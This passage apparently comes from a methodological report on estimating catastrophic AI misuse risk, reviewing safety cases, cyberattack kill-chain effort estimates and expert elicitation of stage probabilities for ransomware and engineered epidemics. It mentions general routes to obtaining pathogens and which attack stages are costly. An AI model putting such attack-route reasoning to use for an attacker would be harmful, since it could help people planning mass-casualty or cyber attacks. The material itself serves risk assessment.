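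The template guards against missed routes differently for conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer has to justify the list of risk models, for instance by having outside specialists review it. The researchers note that governments keep some methods of attack secret, and suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. There is no list of novel attacks to check, so the developer monitors how people use the AI and how attacks are changing, promises to revise the safety case if something new appears, and prepares to take the AI offline quickly.

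The categories "conventional" and "novel" cover every attack by definition, but the developer's list of conventional attacks may be incomplete. An unexpected combination of known techniques still counts as conventional, and the argument fails if the developer left it out. Monitoring might catch such an attack, but only after someone has used it.

Relying on monitoring weakens the developer's conclusion from "the AI cannot help with an unlisted attack" to "I would notice such an attack and respond in time." The researchers argue that even this may not hold, because harm could spread faster than the response and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer who has published a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it. Monitoring works best against crimes that attackers repeat, because the early cases serve as a warning, but even the first engineered epidemic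 could be catastrophic.

The researchers think uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the main challenge for such safety cases. They treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. A developer could then never claim a total risk lower than the probability she gives to the list being incomplete, as in Bishop and colleagues' calculation.

### Costly stages and unavoidable stages

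Rodriguez and colleagues chose their challenges by looking for the stages that hold attackers back. They began with seven types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and attacks that exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. They favoured types that are common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. To choose them, they drew on more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on detailed records of past intrusions.

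They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to assess thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Each expert took two attacks and estimated, for each phase of the kill chain, how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat that phase without AI. Seven attacks had two reviewers and six had one. The experts could revise their figures after reading a colleague's estimates or comments.

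Rodriguez and colleagues call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Weaponization, in which attackers prepare their malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven. The published results are averages and don't show how much the experts disagreed.

A bottleneck in this sense is a costly stage, which may not be an unavoidable one. Suppose an attacker wants to copy a file out of a company's network and has two ways to do it:

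| Work required | With new malicious software | With an employee's password |
|---|---|---|
| Write the software | 40 days | None |
| Get it running in the network | 9 days | None |
| Persuade an employee to reveal a password | None | 55 days |
| Copy the file out | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 50 days | 56 days |

The attacker takes the route that requires less work, and writing the software makes up 80% of that work. Copying the file makes up 2%, but it is the only stage both routes share. If defenders made it impossible to write new malicious software, the attacker would switch to the password route and need just six more days.

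The effort estimates are still useful for finding where AI could make attacks less laborious, which is what Rodriguez and colleagues ask. If an AI reduced the time needed to write the software from 40 days to 4, the whole attack would take 14 days instead of 50. But an evaluator who takes milestones from a list of laborious stages is choosing the stages that attackers have most reason to avoid.

The experts also estimated the costs for people working without AI, along routes that attackers chose in the past. If AI makes another route cheaper, attackers may switch to it and skip the stages that used to cost the most. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt this way and plan to keep updating their basket.

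### Possessing a biological agent

As the earlier virus example showed, possessing a biological agent is by definition necessary for any attack that uses it, as long as possession by anyone involved meets the milestone. Evaluators need expert judgement for other questions, such as how attackers would obtain the agent, what exactly they would possess, and what they would do if they failed.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, lists four broad ways to obtain a pathogen. Attackers could make it, take it from nature, steal it from a laboratory, or get it from a supplier by deception, bribery or coercion. All four meet the milestone "possesses the agent", but only the first meets "has made the agent". Righetti's own risk model is about making a virus. He estimates how many people could do so, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an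 attempt would start an epidemic. He limits the model to individuals and groups of up to five, and considers the result a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, allow for several ways of obtaining an agent within one stage. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances of success by each route, they use:

P(obtains the agent) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

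With three routes that succeed 3%, 2% and 1% of the time, the result is about 5.9%. A model that included only the best route would use 3%, which would roughly halve its estimate for the whole attack. The formula assumes that the attacker can try every route and that failing at one doesn't make failure at the others more likely. If he is likely to fail at all of them for the same reason, such as a lack of money, the true figure is between 3% and 5.9%.

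The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows why the milestone "possesses a viable agent" needs a more careful definition. Righetti cites an estimate that the sect spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, so money was not its main obstacle. In 1993, its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have caught the disease. Later genetic tests matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines, which is largely harmless to people. The bacteria were alive, so on a literal reading the sect possessed a viable agent. The milestone should therefore require an agent that can cause the disease, in the amount the planned attack needs.

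A vague milestone also makes expert estimates hard to interpret. Suppose an evaluator asks how likely a group is to succeed once it "has the agent". One expert may imagine a small sample of doubtful quality, while another imagines a large stock of a dangerous strain. Their estimates will then differ even if they agree about everything else.

The sect also worked on chemical weapons, and in 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. An expert who had predicted that the sect would fail to obtain a dangerous pathogen would have been right, but that failure would not have shown that the sect was unable to kill people. If the evaluator is worried only about epidemics, she can ignore sarin, because it does not spread from person to person. But a different pathogen could start an epidemic, so her milestone should cover every pathogen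 that could.

A coercive threat can work even if the person making it has no weapon. Righetti includes such threats among the ways to misuse biology, and gives the example of a Chechen separatist leader who threatened to acquire biological weapons from a Soviet laboratory unless Russia released political prisoners.

Experts also disagree about which other stages belong in the chain. Anterola and colleagues use six: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading safeguards and identification. Righetti treats enhancement, which means changing a pathogen to make it more dangerous, as optional. An attacker who uses a known agent unmodified can skip that stage, and one who doesn't mind being identified can skip part of the last stage. If an expert gave enhancement a 10% chance of success, including it would make the estimate ten times too low for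 attackers who don't need it.

Anterola and colleagues consider it contested whether attackers have enough alternative ways to acquire and deliver an agent for the formula above to apply. They think the answer may depend on the type of attacker, and they do not assign numbers to the stages.

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any one technical step blocks every attempt. They preferred to think of several imperfect barriers, each stopping some attackers. An estimate for one stage can then be informative even if that stage doesn't stop everyone, but multiplying the estimates for several stages still leaves out attackers who bypass a barrier.

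### Asking for stage probabilities

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. For one, a ransomware attack on a small company, they asked human experts for estimates. The stages are tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, such as gaining access or moving between machines. The researchers left out a tactic if they saw no clear way that failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They then assumed that every remaining tactic was necessary and multiplied the success rates, each conditional on success at the previous tactic.

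This rule resembles the removal test from automated planning, but it relies on the modellers' judgement instead of a complete list of actions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers need not use every ATT&CK tactic. They also note that some tactics improve an attacker's chances without being strictly required, which their model cannot represent.

An outside expert reviewed each model before the researchers asked a larger group to estimate how AI would change each factor in it, including the success rate at each stage. The group estimated only these factors, so a route missing from the model would not show up as disagreement between their estimates. To test whether a stage is necessary, an evaluator could ask experts to describe a successful attack without it. As with the blocking test, finding such an attack would be much more informative than failing to find one.

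Murray and colleagues allow for alternative techniques within a tactic. Suppose an attacker has two independent techniques that work 30% and 20% of the time. If he needs both, he succeeds 6% of the time. If either is enough and he can try both, he succeeds 44% of the time. If either is enough but he can try only one, he succeeds between 20% and 30% of the time, depending on how he chooses. So the modeller's decision about how the techniques combine can change the result sevenfold, even if every expert agrees on the two success rates.

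The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They did this for several levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest task the AI could solve on a security benchmark. The full exercise called for about 50 estimates per expert, with reasons. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and gave a second round of estimates.

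The experts disagreed less about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Modest disagreements about each stage also grow when the evaluator multiplies the probabilities together. If one expert gives each of ten stages an 80% chance and another gives each 70%, their estimates for the whole attack are 10.7% and 2.8%, almost a fourfold difference.

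The experts' stated uncertainty was not always a good guide to how much to trust them. An expert whose estimate is far from the group average should usually be less sure and give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same figure for one factor at every level of AI ability.

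Righetti asked six specialists and five highly rated forecasters to review his biological model in March and April 2025. He advised them to spend about five hours on the review. They read a draft of his reasoning, gave low and high estimates for each part of the model, and saw what the model implied. They then gave their overall judgement of the risk, which could differ from the model's result.

Righetti put the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a very small group at 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The reviewers' median was 0.1%, and their typical range was 0.01% to 1%, which reflects how unsure a typical reviewer was, not how much the reviewers disagreed. For a future in which AI makes it much easier to produce a virus and plan an attack, he estimated 1.0% and they estimated 0.6%. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the reviewers had already read his argument.

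An evaluator can also ask about the whole outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's, because he counted only very small groups and set the threshold at 10,000 deaths.

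A question about the whole outcome lets an expert count any route she can think of, whether or not a modeller listed it, just as a complete run lets an agent try any route. It gives less insight than stage questions into why experts disagree. An evaluator could ask the same experts both kinds of question. If their estimate for the whole attack is well above the product of their stage estimates, they may be counting other routes, or they may just be inconsistent. The evaluator can then ask which routes they counted.

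Experts can also misjudge how soon AI will get past a barrier. Most survey respondents expected that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A stage that experts included because the alternatives seemed too difficult may therefore stop being necessary as AI improves, unlike a stage that is necessary by definition.

New evidence can bring forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that estimates of biological risk converged after respondents saw the results of a laboratory trial with novices. But the respondents also saw each other's forecasts, so some of the convergence may be due to people moving towards the group.

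In cybersecurity, evaluators can at least compare expert estimates with what agents do. Anterola and colleagues took stage probabilities from an expert model of ransomware and applied them to a different attack, the takeover of a company's network. The experts had expected AI to help most with getting in and running malicious code. On AISI's cyber range, agents had the most trouble moving between machines and getting the data out. When Anterola and colleagues varied the success rates of those two stages within plausible limits, the chance of completing the attack ranged from about 5% to 12%. They therefore treat the borrowed figures as placeholders.

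Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no outcomes against which to check estimates for a complete attack. Experts can judge more carefully and state their uncertainty, but nobody can validate their estimates. Nobody has yet published a biological exercise that estimates every stage of an attack against an explicit baseline using a method that AI companies have agreed on.
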